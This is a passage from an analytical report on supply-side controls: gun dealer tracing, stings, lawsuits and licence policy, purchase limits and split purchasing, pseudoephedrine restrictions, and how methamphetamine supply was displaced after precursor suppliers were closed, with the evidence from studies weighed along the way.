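The measure has weaknesses. Police can request a trace for any investigative reason, according to ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*, so some traced guns may never have been used in a crime. The count also rises when people buy more guns, even if dealers behave no differently. In California, handgun purchases tripled between 2010 and 2020. Among handguns from violent crimes there, the share that police recovered within a year of the last recorded sale rose from 7% in 2010 to 33% in 2021,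 and some of that rise probably reflects the larger number of new guns. ATF also can't trace homemade guns without serial numbers, which made up about 20% of the state's recovered guns by 2021.

### A few shops and many guns

According to Wintemute, 1,020 of the country's 83,272 licensed retailers (1.2%) accounted for 57.4% of all traced guns in 1998. Capitol Fax's *Almost 60 percent of seized Chicago guns came from out of state* (2017) reports that ten dealers sold nearly a quarter of the guns that Chicago police recovered between 2013 and 2016. These figures don't by themselves show that a few bad dealers arm most criminals.

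But a busy shop sells more guns of every kind, including ones that later turn up in crimes. Trader Sports, a Californian shop with many traces, made this argument in court papers, East Bay Express reported. The argument is strong. Laqueur and colleagues found that 10% of California's dealers accounted for 95% of crime guns before adjustment for sales. After the adjustment, about 12.5% of dealers accounted for close to 25% of crime guns, only about twice their share if crime guns were spread evenly across dealers.

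Sales volume doesn't fully explain why some retailers have more traces than others, though. Wintemute calculated how many traces each of the 573 Californian retailers that sold at least 50 handguns a year should have had at the group's average rate, given how many handguns it had sold and how long ago. Sixty had significantly more than expected. Their median rate was 5.6 traces per 1,000 gun-years (a gun-year is one gun out of the shop for one year), compared with 1.1 for a random sample of the others. The test had a 5% threshold, so chance alone could have put up to about 29 of the 573 retailers in the high-trace group. Location may also have put some there, since the odds of being in the group were almost seven times higher for retailers near a place where police traced every gun they recovered.

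Some dealers seem to keep selling guns that end up in crimes, which bad luck alone should not produce. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, which follows Californian handguns sold from 1996 to 2021, reports that a handgun was more likely to end up in a crime if a larger share of its dealer's other recent sales had done so, even after accounting for sales volume. Some shops apparently attract riskier buyers, screen them less well, or both.

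Dealers who refuse a higher share of sales also sell more guns that end up in crime, even though a refusal means that the background check worked. The likely reason is that a shop where many barred people try to buy in person also gets many people buying on their behalf. Laqueur and colleagues suggest that police could use the refusal rate to choose which shops to investigate. But a high rate is not evidence of wrongdoing, and punishing dealers for it would give them a reason to stop refusing people.

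### One shop in Milwaukee

In the late 1990s, one gun shop sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals soon after sale. On May 9, 1999, the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel reported that the shop had sold more crime guns than any other in the country. The next day, the shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns, often called "Saturday night specials", which were popular with criminals.

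The original evaluation compared gun recoveries before and after the change. The number of the shop's recently sold guns that turned up in crime fell by 73%, and the flow of new trafficked guns to criminals across the city fell by 44%. A second study by the same research group, published in 2012, found a 68% fall at the shop but a 43% rise at other dealers.

To compare the two results, the table applies each study's percentages to a hypothetical 100 quickly recovered guns, of which the shop had sold 55 before the change.

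| Source of the guns | Before | After, original evaluation | After, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | 55 | 15 | 18 |
| Other dealers | 45 | 41 | 64 |
| Whole city | 100 | 56 | 82 |

On the original figures, the shop's sales account for 40 of the 44-gun drop, with no sign that buyers went elsewhere. On the later figures, the extra 19 guns from other dealers offset about half of the shop's improvement, and the city's total falls by only 18%. That total depends on the assumed 55 and is not a finding of the study. The rise at other dealers could be displacement, the shift of illegal supply to another source when one closes, or it could have a separate cause. Both sets of figures imply that one shop's decision reduced the city's supply, but their estimates of the reduction differ by more than a factor of two.

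In 2003 Congress used a rider to a spending bill to restrict ATF's release of trace data. Afterwards, the number of the shop's guns that police recovered within a year of sale roughly tripled, rising by 203%. In the example, that would take the shop from 18 guns back to about 53, close to where it started.

The cheap handguns explain only part of these swings. Webster (2025), in *Expert Report by Daniel W. Webster, ScD, MPH*, reports that recoveries of the shop's other guns fell by 48% after 1999 and rose by 78% after the 2003 rider. Webster, who led the research, infers that the shop had changed more than its product range. If so, publicity made the shop more careful, but only while outsiders could still see the trace figures. The timing fits, although one shop's history can't separate the effect of the rider from anything else that changed there in 2003. Webster also wrote this account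 as a paid expert for Philadelphia in its suit against two gun shops, and it leaves out the 43% rise at other dealers. (It gives the fall at the Milwaukee shop as 66%, slightly less than the published 68%.)

Laqueur and colleagues note that the rider has also prevented detailed research on traces except at the local level. They could study California only because the state keeps its own copy of the data.

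### Stings in three cities

According to Webster (2003), Chicago police ran undercover stings in November 1998 that caught many of the dozen dealers who sold the most crime guns making blatantly illegal sales. ATF then investigated the dealers, and several faced prosecution. Detroit and Gary, Indiana, also combined stings with lawsuits. Capital B reports that undercover buyers in Gary tried to get guns through a straw purchaser, and that the results became the basis of a suit against local dealers and large manufacturers such as Smith & Wesson and Glock.

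Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, tested whether the number of guns that police recovered within a year of sale changed after the stings. In Chicago the number fell abruptly by 46.4%, and even the low end of the 95% confidence interval (30.5% to 58.6%) is a large effect. In Detroit the number fell gradually, which is harder to attribute to a sudden event, and the researchers say only that the stings "may have contributed" to the fall. Comparison cities showed no change at the same time as Chicago or Detroit.

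In Gary there was no significant change, possibly because the city is small. It had about 100,000 residents, compared with nearly three million in Chicago, so its police would have recovered far fewer new guns, and only a very large change would have stood out from chance. The Chicago stings also reached many of the area's biggest sources, and federal prosecutions followed. Stings may work only when other dealers expect to be targeted next. But three cities are too few to tell these explanations apart, and the stings in Gary may just not have worked.

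Webster believes the stings made other dealers in the Chicago and Detroit areas more vigilant, which would explain why the supply to a whole city fell when police had caught only some of its dealers. In the diverter's arithmetic, the stings raised dealers' perceived chance of being caught. Everyone who knows about an ordinary straw purchase has a reason to keep quiet, so stings are also well suited to these cases because they create a witness.

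A citywide count of new guns covers every dealer, so it would include guns from buyers who moved to another shop, but not older guns that were stolen or bought from a private seller instead. The fall in Chicago was therefore in the supply of new guns to criminals, and their total supply of guns may have fallen by less.

New York City sent undercover buyers to out-of-state dealers whose names had come up in trafficking investigations. Of the dealers it caught, 24 settled with the city and agreed to follow practices for preventing straw sales and theft, under a court-appointed monitor. Webster obtained sales records from ten of them and found that the probability of New York police later recovering a gun these dealers had sold dropped by 82%.

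That is the largest effect in any of these studies, but it probably overstates what such settlements can do. The city picked dealers with bad track records, some of which would have improved anyway because they were partly due to chance. The ten dealers with usable records may also have been among the better organised of the 24. And the figure covers only guns from those ten dealers, so it doesn't show whether traffickers switched to other shops.

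### Removing dealers in bulk

In 1993 and 1994 the federal government took a much less selective approach, raising fees and tightening procedures for gun dealers' licences, partly to drive out licence holders who weren't running a genuine business. Many small dealers gave up their licences. *Federal Legislation and Gun Markets* (Koper, 2002) found that the dealers who dropped out had supplied about a third of the guns that police recovered and traced.

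Gun crime fell sharply over the same period, but it is unclear how much of the dropouts' third of the supply disappeared and how much moved to the dealers who remained. Guns from the dropouts had not reached criminals any faster than other dealers' guns, and Koper could not establish that they were more likely to end up in crime. If the dropouts were ordinary dealers, most of their customers, including the straw buyers, could have gone to another shop. The Milwaukee shop was different because so many of its guns reached criminals quickly.

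California has tried to close its worst dealers one by one. In 2010, a quarter of the state's retailers accounted for half of the crime guns that police recovered within a year of sale. By 2019, a quarter accounted for 35%. State officials told Laqueur and colleagues that the state's efforts to shut down "dirty dealers" may be the reason, but straw buyers spreading their purchases across more shops could also explain the change.

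### What a court can make a seller pay for

Around 25 years ago, Chicago, New Orleans, Gary and several other cities sued gun makers over the supply of illegal guns. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, ProPublica recounts. The act blocks most suits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. One of its exceptions covers a company that causes the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns.

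Mexico tried to use that exception when it sued American gun makers, arguing that they had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale the makers had helped with, and that the makers sold to distributors rather than directly to dealers. Failing to police dealers further down the chain did not amount to aiding and abetting their crimes.

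The ruling makes it hard to hold a maker responsible for what a dealer does two steps down the supply chain. It gives less protection to the dealer, who sells to the straw buyer in person. In one case that the New York State Bar Association describes, a jury awarded nearly $6 million against a dealer that had sold a gun to a straw buyer acting for Julius Burton, who was too young to buy it himself. Burton used the gun to shoot two Milwaukee police officers. The parties later settled.

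Chicago is suing Westforth Sports, an Indiana shop that was the third-largest source of guns recovered in the city from 2013 to 2016. An Illinois appeals court reinstated the suit, and in May 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the shop's challenge, according to Everytown Law's *Chicago Sues Westforth Sports for Selling Hundreds of Guns to Straw Purchasers*. The challenge concerned only whether Illinois courts could hear the case, so it did not settle whether Westforth had done anything wrong. If such suits can go ahead, a dealer can't avoid a city's courts just by being across a state line.

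Some states have also passed laws designed to fit the exception in the 2005 act. New York's law allows suits against makers and sellers that knowingly or recklessly contribute to a public danger, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2025, according to Napoli Shkolnik's *Second Circuit Clears Path for Gun Violence Victims and NY Communities*. *Trigger Warnings (2025)* argues that supporters hope for litigation on the scale of the tobacco cases. Indiana, by contrast, passed a law intended to end Gary's suit, the last of the original group.

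### Inspections and the loss of a licence

ATF can also revoke a dealer's licence. Under the "zero tolerance" policy it adopted in 2021, a dealer who wilfully committed a serious violation, such as failing to run a background check, would normally lose the licence for the first violation. The director could make exceptions, and dealers could appeal, as Just Security notes. Revocations after inspections rose from 88 in 2022 to 157 in 2023, according to *ATF Updates Its Policy After Quashing Previous “Zero-Tolerance”* in America's 1st Freedom.

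Dealers objected that ATF was treating honest mistakes as crimes. NRA-ILA (2025), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argued that the law required proof of wilfulness and that ATF got round this by declaring certain violations wilful in themselves. Some of the rules are confusing. For example, a dealer may be unsure whether to run a background check when returning a repaired gun to its owner. The Trace (2025) reported that ATF softened the policy in August 2024 after shop owners complained about closures over minor infractions.

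The Justice Department repealed the policy in April 2025, and the next month ATF issued a replacement that has inspectors consider all the circumstances of a violation. Daniel Driscoll, then ATF's acting director, said that dealers had faced penalties for errors such as forgetting to put their licence number on forms. The new policy only "recommends" revocation in certain situations, according to Smoking Gun, a campaign group that opposes the change.

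Both policies depend on inspections. Smoking Gun estimates that a typical dealer is inspected once every 15 to 20 years, or a chance of about 5% to 7% in any year. Even a severe penalty may not deter much at those odds. Targeting shops whose guns are often recovered soon after sale would raise the odds for the dealers who matter most, without adding inspectors. Revocation figures can't show whether zero tolerance reduced diversion, because they measure how strictly ATF enforced its rules, not how many guns reached criminals.

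### How much a dealer can be expected to notice

Wintemute notes that in ATF's 2000 report, corrupt dealers appeared in under a tenth of the trafficking cases but were linked to 48% of the trafficked guns. Gun dealers' strongest argument is that very few of them are criminals. Keane, in *ATF Gun Trafficking Report Accidentally Concludes, Gun Shops Are NOT The Problem*, relies on ATF's finding that licensed dealers were the traffickers in only 1.6% of its recent investigations, but that figure is a share of cases and doesn't measure the share of guns linked to those dealers.

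The 1.6% also leaves out dealers who don't conspire with anyone but sell to straw buyers they should have refused. Webster helped survey a small group of people active in Baltimore's underground gun market, and nearly a third said they knew of shops where certain employees would sell off the books or allow an obvious straw purchase. ATF's files may list such a shop only as the place where a straw buyer went.

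Records from the Philadelphia suit give a rough idea of how many straw buyers a careful clerk would catch. Prosecutors had charged 27 people over straw purchases of 114 guns at the two shops. A former ATF agent working for the city reviewed the paperwork for warning signs such as cash payments, mistakes on forms and repeat purchases of nearly identical guns. He concluded that the signs were or should have been obvious to staff for 11 of the 27 buyers. Even the city's own expert, then, did not think most of the straw buyers stood out clearly, but the 11 who did had bought 78 of the guns, about two thirds of the total.

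## Purchase limits and how buyers split orders to stay under them

One warning sign in the Philadelphia paperwork was customers who kept buying nearly identical guns. A purchase limit caps how much one person may buy in a given period, so the clerk can refuse a sale over the limit without judging the buyer's intentions. Most lawful buyers never reach the cap, but a trafficker usually needs far more than it allows.

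Traffickers can get around a purchase limit by recruiting more buyers. This is called split purchasing, or smurfing in the drug trade and structuring in banking, and it can defeat any threshold, including the computing thresholds in some proposed rules for cloud customers. If the limit is L per person per month and a trafficker wants a quantity Q in a month, he needs Q ÷ L buyers, rounded up. The limit raises his costs, because recruits want to be paid, and his chance of being caught, because each recruit is a possible witness, but it doesn't cap what he can get. How much it raises them depends on how hard it is to find another buyer and whether a shop can tell that a customer has already reached the limit elsewhere.

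### One handgun a month in Virginia

ATF traced 41% of a sample of guns seized in New York City in 1991 to dealers in Virginia, according to the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Study of Virginia's Law on Handgun Purchase Limits* (1996). Pistols that cost under $100 in a shop could sell for $300 to $600 on the street. One trafficker, Edward Daily, hired several straw buyers to get about 150 handguns in Virginia and North Carolina, and made $300 to $600 on each in New York.

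From July 1993, Virginia barred anyone except a licensed dealer from buying more than one handgun in any 30 days. A person with a good reason to buy more could apply to the State Police and go through a more thorough background check. In the first two years 830 people applied, most of them collectors, and the police approved 763. Buyers couldn't easily get around the limit by going to another shop, because dealers had to call the State Police before each sale and the police could keep a log of buyers' names for a year. The limit didn't cover private sales. Under it, Daily would have needed 150 people to buy 150 handguns from dealers in a month, or ten people buying for 15 months.

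*Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms*, by Weil and Knox, is the main evidence on the law. Both worked for the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, a gun control campaign group. They took 14,606 recovered guns that ATF had traced to dealers in the Southeast and compared Virginia's share of those bought before the law with its share of those bought afterwards.

| Where police recovered the gun | Virginia's share, bought before the law | Virginia's share, bought after | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
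|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the US | 27% (3,201 of 11,876) | 19% (519 of 2,730) | 0.64 (0.58–0.71) |
| Five northeastern states | 34.8% (1,103 of 3,169) | 15.5% (142 of 919) | 0.34 (0.28–0.41) |

The odds ratio compares Virginia guns with guns from the other southeastern states. In the Northeast, the odds were 1,103 to 2,066 (0.53) before the law and 142 to 777 (0.18) afterwards, which gives a ratio of 0.34. In their original report, the researchers called this a 66% reduction in likelihood, but it is a reduction in the odds. Virginia's share of the southeastern guns fell by about 55%.

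A fall in Virginia's share of traced guns doesn't show that fewer guns reached criminals. Suppose northeastern police had traced 100 guns to the Southeast before the law, 35 of them to Virginia. If 23 of those 35 had disappeared, Virginia's share would have dropped to 12 out of 77, or about 16%. If 19 of the 35 had come from Georgia instead, its share would have dropped to 16 out of 100, with no change in the total. Weil and Knox acknowledged that they could not measure this displacement, and Weil told reporters that traffickers now had to look elsewhere, as The Virginian-Pilot reported in *Study Shows State Law Is Disruptive to Gun-Trafficking* (1995). Some appear to have turned to Georgia. Multiple purchases rose there after Virginia's law passed, and the state became the leading source in the Southeast, according to the Virginia commission.

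Traffickers may also have switched from South Carolina to Virginia after South Carolina limited buyers to one pistol in 30 days in the mid-1970s. South Carolina had once been a leading source of the guns that ATF traced from New York, with a share that the commission gives as both 20% and 39%. By 1992 its share was only 3%, and Virginia had taken its place, although many other things had also changed since the limit began.

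Paul Blackman, a researcher and lobbyist for the National Rifle Association, told the commission that traced guns were not a random sample of crime guns and that ATF had shifted its attention away from Virginia. Weil and Knox argued that such a bias was unlikely because nobody knows where a gun came from until it has been traced. Their argument works well for any single gun but less well for the national figures, which also depend on which cities ask for traces. However, the fall was just as clear in New York alone, from 38.2% to 15.3%.

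Blackman's stronger objection was that Virginia had changed other laws too. In 1991 a man from the Bronx got a Virginia driving licence without proving he lived there, then bought five cheap pistols and sold them in New York. The state rewrote its identification rules for gun buyers in 1992, and the new rules might have stopped him even without a monthly limit. No one checked how many of the traced guns had come from multiple purchases. But the study also counted rifles and shotguns, which the law didn't cover, and including them would tend to hide some of the law's effect.

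The law probably made Virginia a worse place to buy guns for resale in the Northeast, but it is unknown whether it left criminals there with fewer guns. The National Research Council later judged American data on firearms and violence too weak to support strong conclusions about gun control measures in general (National Academies, *Data on Firearms and Violence Too Weak to Settle Policy Debates*, 2004).

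### Nine grams a month

Federal controls cut off bulk suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in the 1990s, and producers turned to cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which they could buy in shops. A 2000 federal law lowered the threshold for regulated sales to 9 grams but exempted blister packs, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg recount in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). States began restricting these medicines in 2004, and Congress followed with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in 2006.

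The act limits each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in 30 days, however many purchases the customer makes. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check identification, and record each sale in a logbook that the customer signs.

Someone who wants a kilogram a month therefore needs 112 buyers, each buying up to the monthly limit of 9 grams. The daily limit means each buyer needs at least three days to reach 9 grams, so the whole order takes more than 330 purchases. The resale markup can pay for this effort. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that a box costing $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) also gives sales figures that imply an average box contains about 2 grams, so one person's monthly allowance is about four boxes. Reselling them would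 earn a profit of roughly $90 to $370, which the recruit and the organiser would share. Recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly.

Under the paper system, a bulk buyer didn't need that many recruits. Each shop kept its own logbook, so a clerk couldn't tell that a customer had bought the daily maximum at another pharmacy an hour earlier. The limit applied to the customer's total purchases, but calculating that total meant collecting the logbooks from every shop in the area and comparing them by hand, which police sometimes did long after the sales. In practice, the law capped only what one person could buy from each shop, so a buyer could exceed the limit by driving to several.

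### Fewer laboratories but no less methamphetamine

Even limits that buyers could evade had a large effect on laboratories at first. Dobkin and colleagues studied the 35 states that restricted over-the-counter sales between 2004 and 2006. Most of these states combined a cap on quantity with rules on identification, logbooks or where shops kept the medicine, so the study can't isolate the effect of the cap. The researchers used difference-in-differences, as in Siegel's study of gun permits, but with monthly figures. They also let each state follow its own trend, which makes it less likely that they mistook an existing decline for an effect of the law.

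The researchers estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. The number of small laboratories fell the most, so domestic production fell by only about 25%. But they found no rise in the purity-adjusted price of methamphetamine, no significant change in consumption and no change in drug arrests. They concluded that users had found supplies from outside their state.

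They measured consumption indirectly, through positive drug tests among employees and hospital patients, and the employee data ended in April 2006, too early to follow the last states for long. They could have missed a small fall in consumption. GAO cites an official estimate that Mexican trafficking organisations made about 80% of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States. That estimate dates from a few years later and includes some production in California, but if domestic laboratories supplied very roughly a fifth of the market, a 25% cut in their output would remove only about 5% of the total supply.

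Closing drug laboratories helps even when drug use doesn't change, because the laboratories burn and poison people and contaminate homes. Between 2007 and 2011, Tennessee took 1,625 children from homes with laboratories into foster care, at a cost of about $70 million.

The gains didn't last nationally. Police reported 24,155 laboratory incidents in 2004, 6,951 in 2007 and 15,314 in 2010. These counts include dump sites and seized equipment as well as working laboratories. Officials blamed the rebound on split purchasing and a simpler way of making small batches, which let users produce their own supply with less pseudoephedrine.

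### Blocking the sale at the counter

Linking shops' logbooks seems the natural way to catch buyers who split purchases between them. By the end of 2012, 17 states used the National Precursor Log Exchange, an electronic system that pseudoephedrine manufacturers paid for. The clerk enters the customer's details before the sale, and an alert to refuse it appears if the customer has already reached the limit, counting purchases in other participating states. In 2011 the system blocked about 435,000 purchases, or roughly one for every 36 that went through.

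Those blocks don't measure how much diversion the system prevented. Some of the blocked customers were surely ordinary people who had come back too soon. Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* mentions a person in Pennsylvania who couldn't buy Sudafed during the cold season for that reason. Other blocked customers may have sent a friend to the same counter the next day.

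Laboratory counts give no sign that tracking worked. GAO looked at the three states that had used it longest:

| State (tracking began) | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky (2008) | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma (2006) | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee (2006) | 603 | 2,326 |

Incidents nationwide roughly doubled over the same years, so these states did worse than the country as a whole. But GAO had no comparison group for them, and incidents might have risen even more without tracking. States with a growing problem are also more likely to adopt a new system.

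Real-time blocking stops one person from buying at many shops, but it doesn't stop a group whose members each visit one shop, and it can't detect one person using many names. In 2012 police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams, and the system had blocked them once. Eight people buying the maximum under their own names could have bought 648 grams in the same time, so the false IDs gained the ring very little extra medicine. Their main use was probably to keep the same few names from reaching the limit month after month.

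Blocking illegal purchases also makes investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee previously used systems that recorded these purchases without preventing them, and officers could use a violation to get a search warrant and perhaps find a laboratory. After the states switched to a system that blocked sales, a buyer who tried to exceed the limit was turned away before committing that offence, and officers told GAO that investigations took longer. The new system still helped officers watch known suspects. It once emailed a Tennessee task force when a man on its watch list bought pseudoephedrine, and the officers found that he had sold it to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi.

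Western Australia made a similar system compulsory in November 2010, after more than three years of voluntary use. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) analysed 2.57 million requests for pseudoephedrine at 572 pharmacies. Total requests didn't jump when the system became compulsory, and afterwards they fell by about 7% a year, compared with a statistically insignificant 3% a year before. Refused sales had been growing by 14% a year, but after a lag of six to eight months they began to fall by about 20% a year.

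The researchers took the fall in refusals as a sign that the system had dealt with suspicious buyers. Some buyers may well have given up, but refusals would also have fallen if buyers had learned to stay under the threshold or send other people. Pharmacies refused under 1% of requests anyway, and the study had no comparison state and no data on laboratories. It shows a modest drop in demand at pharmacies but doesn't show that methamphetamine production fell.

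### Requiring a prescription

Oregon in July 2006 and Mississippi in July 2010 went further and made pseudoephedrine prescription-only. Neither state capped the amount a doctor could prescribe, but the rule makes it harder to recruit buyers for split purchases. An organiser who could once have sent anyone with an ID into a pharmacy now has to find people who can each get a prescription from a doctor or nurse. Gun permits work in a similar way.

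Three analyses of the effect on laboratories reached different conclusions. GAO used a difference-in-differences model for Oregon. Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues looked for breaks in each state's monthly seizure data and compared both states with nearby ones (*Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only*, 2012). Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi with a synthetic state, as in the studies of background checks (*Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, 2015).

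| Analysis | Oregon | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Over 90% fewer incidents | Too little data to model |
| Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues | No significant effect | 50% fewer seizures |
| Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker | Not studied | 77% fewer small laboratories |

On Oregon, the time-series result is more convincing. Incidents there fell from 632 in 2004 to 232 in 2005, before the prescription rule existed, and to 67 in 2006. Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues call this a floor effect, meaning the number was already too low to fall much further. GAO's model compared average rates up to 2006 with average rates afterwards, so its estimate of the prescription rule's effect could include a decline that earlier restrictions had caused. GAO attributes the disagreement to differences in method and to its use of a later, fuller version of the seizure data. It also checked neighbouring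 states and found no similar effect. Yet the raw counts for Washington, which didn't require prescriptions, fell by 94% between 2005 and 2011, nearly as much as Oregon's 95%.

Mississippi is a better test because it still had many laboratories. Incidents there fell from 960 in 2009 to 321 in 2011. GAO points out that incidents also fell by more than half in neighbouring Arkansas and Louisiana, whereas Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues found no comparable decline nearby. The findings may differ because their data stopped in early 2011, around the time federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out. Police had less reason to report incidents until the money returned in October, so some of the later fall in all these states may have come from reduced reporting.

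The synthetic comparison handles that problem better because the money ran out everywhere at once. Over about two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in its synthetic counterpart. When Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker applied the same method to each of the other states, none showed as large an effect. Their estimated reduction is larger than the 50% in the time-series study partly because they covered only small laboratories and compared Mississippi with a counterpart where numbers were still growing.

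Nearly three quarters of the synthetic state came from Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky, all of which had some form of electronic tracking. The result is therefore close to a direct comparison between prescriptions and tracking, and it strongly favours prescriptions. It may overstate the benefit, though, because any Mississippi producers who moved to Tennessee would have lowered the count in Mississippi and raised it in the synthetic state.

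Some buyers crossed the border. After neighbouring states joined the tracking system, it recorded more than 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi IDs. Many of these buyers may have had colds, but sheriff's officers on the Gulf Coast believed that a substantial share of the purchases went to laboratories. In 2011 Arkansas began requiring either a local ID or a prescription, and in 2012 Alabama passed a law requiring a prescription from residents of prescription-only states. Forged prescriptions and visits to several doctors were a smaller problem, and investigators in Oregon and Mississippi told GAO they knew of no laboratory supplied that way.

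As with the earlier limits, there was no sign that methamphetamine became scarcer. Its price in Mississippi didn't change detectably, though the price data were noisy. Officials in Oregon said supplies from Mexico and other states kept the drug widely available.

### What patients lose

Most people who buy pseudoephedrine have a blocked nose. Purchase limits and tracking cost them a wait at the counter and some privacy, and a person who needs the medicine every day may run into the monthly cap. A prescription rule costs them more. In Mississippi, shops and pharmacies supplied about 749,000 units in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of almost 75%. (The shop figures leave out Walmart.)

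It is unclear how much of that fall was diverted medicine and how much was patients going without. Sales of phenylephrine, the main over-the-counter substitute, fell by about 4%, though they should have risen if patients had switched to it. A group of pharmacy researchers had argued to the Food and Drug Administration that phenylephrine did not work, and some patients may have had the same doubt. Manufacturers had recalled several phenylephrine products. Sales may also have failed to rise because many of the missing customers had never been patients.

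A study backed by the manufacturers' trade association estimated that a national prescription rule would cut use of the medicine by 83% and leave about 60 million people not seeking treatment for colds or allergies, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013). The industry had sales to protect, but its forecast for use was close to what happened in Mississippi. However, pharmacy boards in both states told GAO they had received few or no complaints, and doctors' groups reported no large increase in work. Nobody had surveyed patients after the rules changed. Many could get a prescription by telephone, but someone without insurance or a regular doctor might have to pay for an appointment to buy a box of tablets that used to cost $7.

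## Closing one source and where buyers go next: drug precursors

Pharmacy limits closed many small methamphetamine laboratories without making the drug scarcer, because other producers made up the difference. This is displacement again, and it can move supply to another place or method as well as to another seller. What a closure achieves depends on how much of the lost supply comes back:

fall in total supply = share of supply lost × (1 − fraction of the loss that other sources replace)

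If closing one source removes half the supply, but other sources replace four fifths of the loss, the total falls by only 10%. Replacement takes time, so a closure that looks successful after three months can look like a failure after two years.

A drug producer who loses a supplier has four main ways to carry on. He can find another supplier of the same chemical, or buy an exempt product that contains it. He can get the chemical, or make the drug, in a place with weaker controls. Or he can switch to a method that doesn't need the chemical. (Some buyers can also accept a different good, as Chinese AI companies can by using Chinese-made chips.)

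### Exempt tablets

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 made the United States the first major chemical-producing country with mandatory controls on the ingredients of illegal drugs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Anyone selling a kilogram or more of ephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor, had to check the buyer's identification, keep a record for four years and report suspicious orders. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could stop exports it suspected would reach traffickers.

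But the act exempted medicines that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, including 25-milligram ephedrine tablets. Buyers who had to give their names to get bulk ephedrine could therefore buy the same amount in tablets without doing so.

DEA's *Methamphetamine* (1994) describes the trade that grew up around this "ephedrine loophole". Mail-order firms advertised the tablets in national magazines, in bottles of up to 1,000, with discounts for large orders. Many retailers capped each sale at an amount they thought would not attract the police, but they often waived the cap for anyone with a business licence. Traffickers got licences or ordered under several names. In Salt Lake City, undercover agents told the sellers what the tablets were for and still bought 2.7 million of them, containing about 56 kilograms of ephedrine, over 15 months.

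DEA's record-keeping rules covered ephedrine tablets from April 1994. Soon after, DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* reported a "dramatic change" in what laboratories were using. Operators had switched to products that were still exempt. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) lists the federal laws that followed, many of which closed a gap in an earlier law.

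| In force from | Newly covered | Still exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine | Approved medicines |
| 1994–95 | Tablets with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Medicines that combine ephedrine with another ingredient |
| 1996 | Combination medicines with ephedrine | Most pseudoephedrine medicines |
| 1997 | Pseudoephedrine medicines | Blister packs and other small packages |
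| 2006 | Retail sales in blister packs too | Purchases under the daily and monthly limits |

The first and last rows are 17 years apart. The exemptions were useful because most shops that sell cold medicine don't want to register with a drug agency. When DEA wrote its detailed rules in 1995, it considered exempting retailers but decided that this would leave too many ephedrine sales unregulated. Traffickers can also use an exemption meant for ordinary customers, unless the seller can tell the two apart.

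### The supplier closures of 1995

In mid-1995, US authorities closed two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursor used to make methamphetamine nationally. DEA had estimated that the supply of another chemical used by California's laboratories was also concentrated, with three companies near Oakland providing over 90% of it and one of them about 80%. Some of these companies' buyers were strangers whom traffickers had approached near the premises and paid $50 to make a single purchase. Arresting such a buyer achieves little because traffickers can replace him with another passer-by far more easily than they can replace a supplier with most of the market.

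Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked the drug's price and purity afterward, as well as hospital and treatment admissions, drug tests of people under arrest, arrests and crime. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the level of each measure after an event with its level and pattern beforehand. Much of the evidence came from California.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
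|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
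| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall | |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. If hospitals had started recording drug cases differently, admissions for heroin and cocaine should have changed too, but they did not, according to the systematic review *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray, 2025). There was also no sign that methamphetamine users had switched to heroin, cocaine or marijuana.

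Dobkin and Nicosia think this may have been the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They attribute it to the "highly concentrated" supply of precursors and doubt the result would be easy to repeat for drugs with more scattered sources. They also call it disappointing that so large a shock brought only temporary relief and no drop in property or violent crime.

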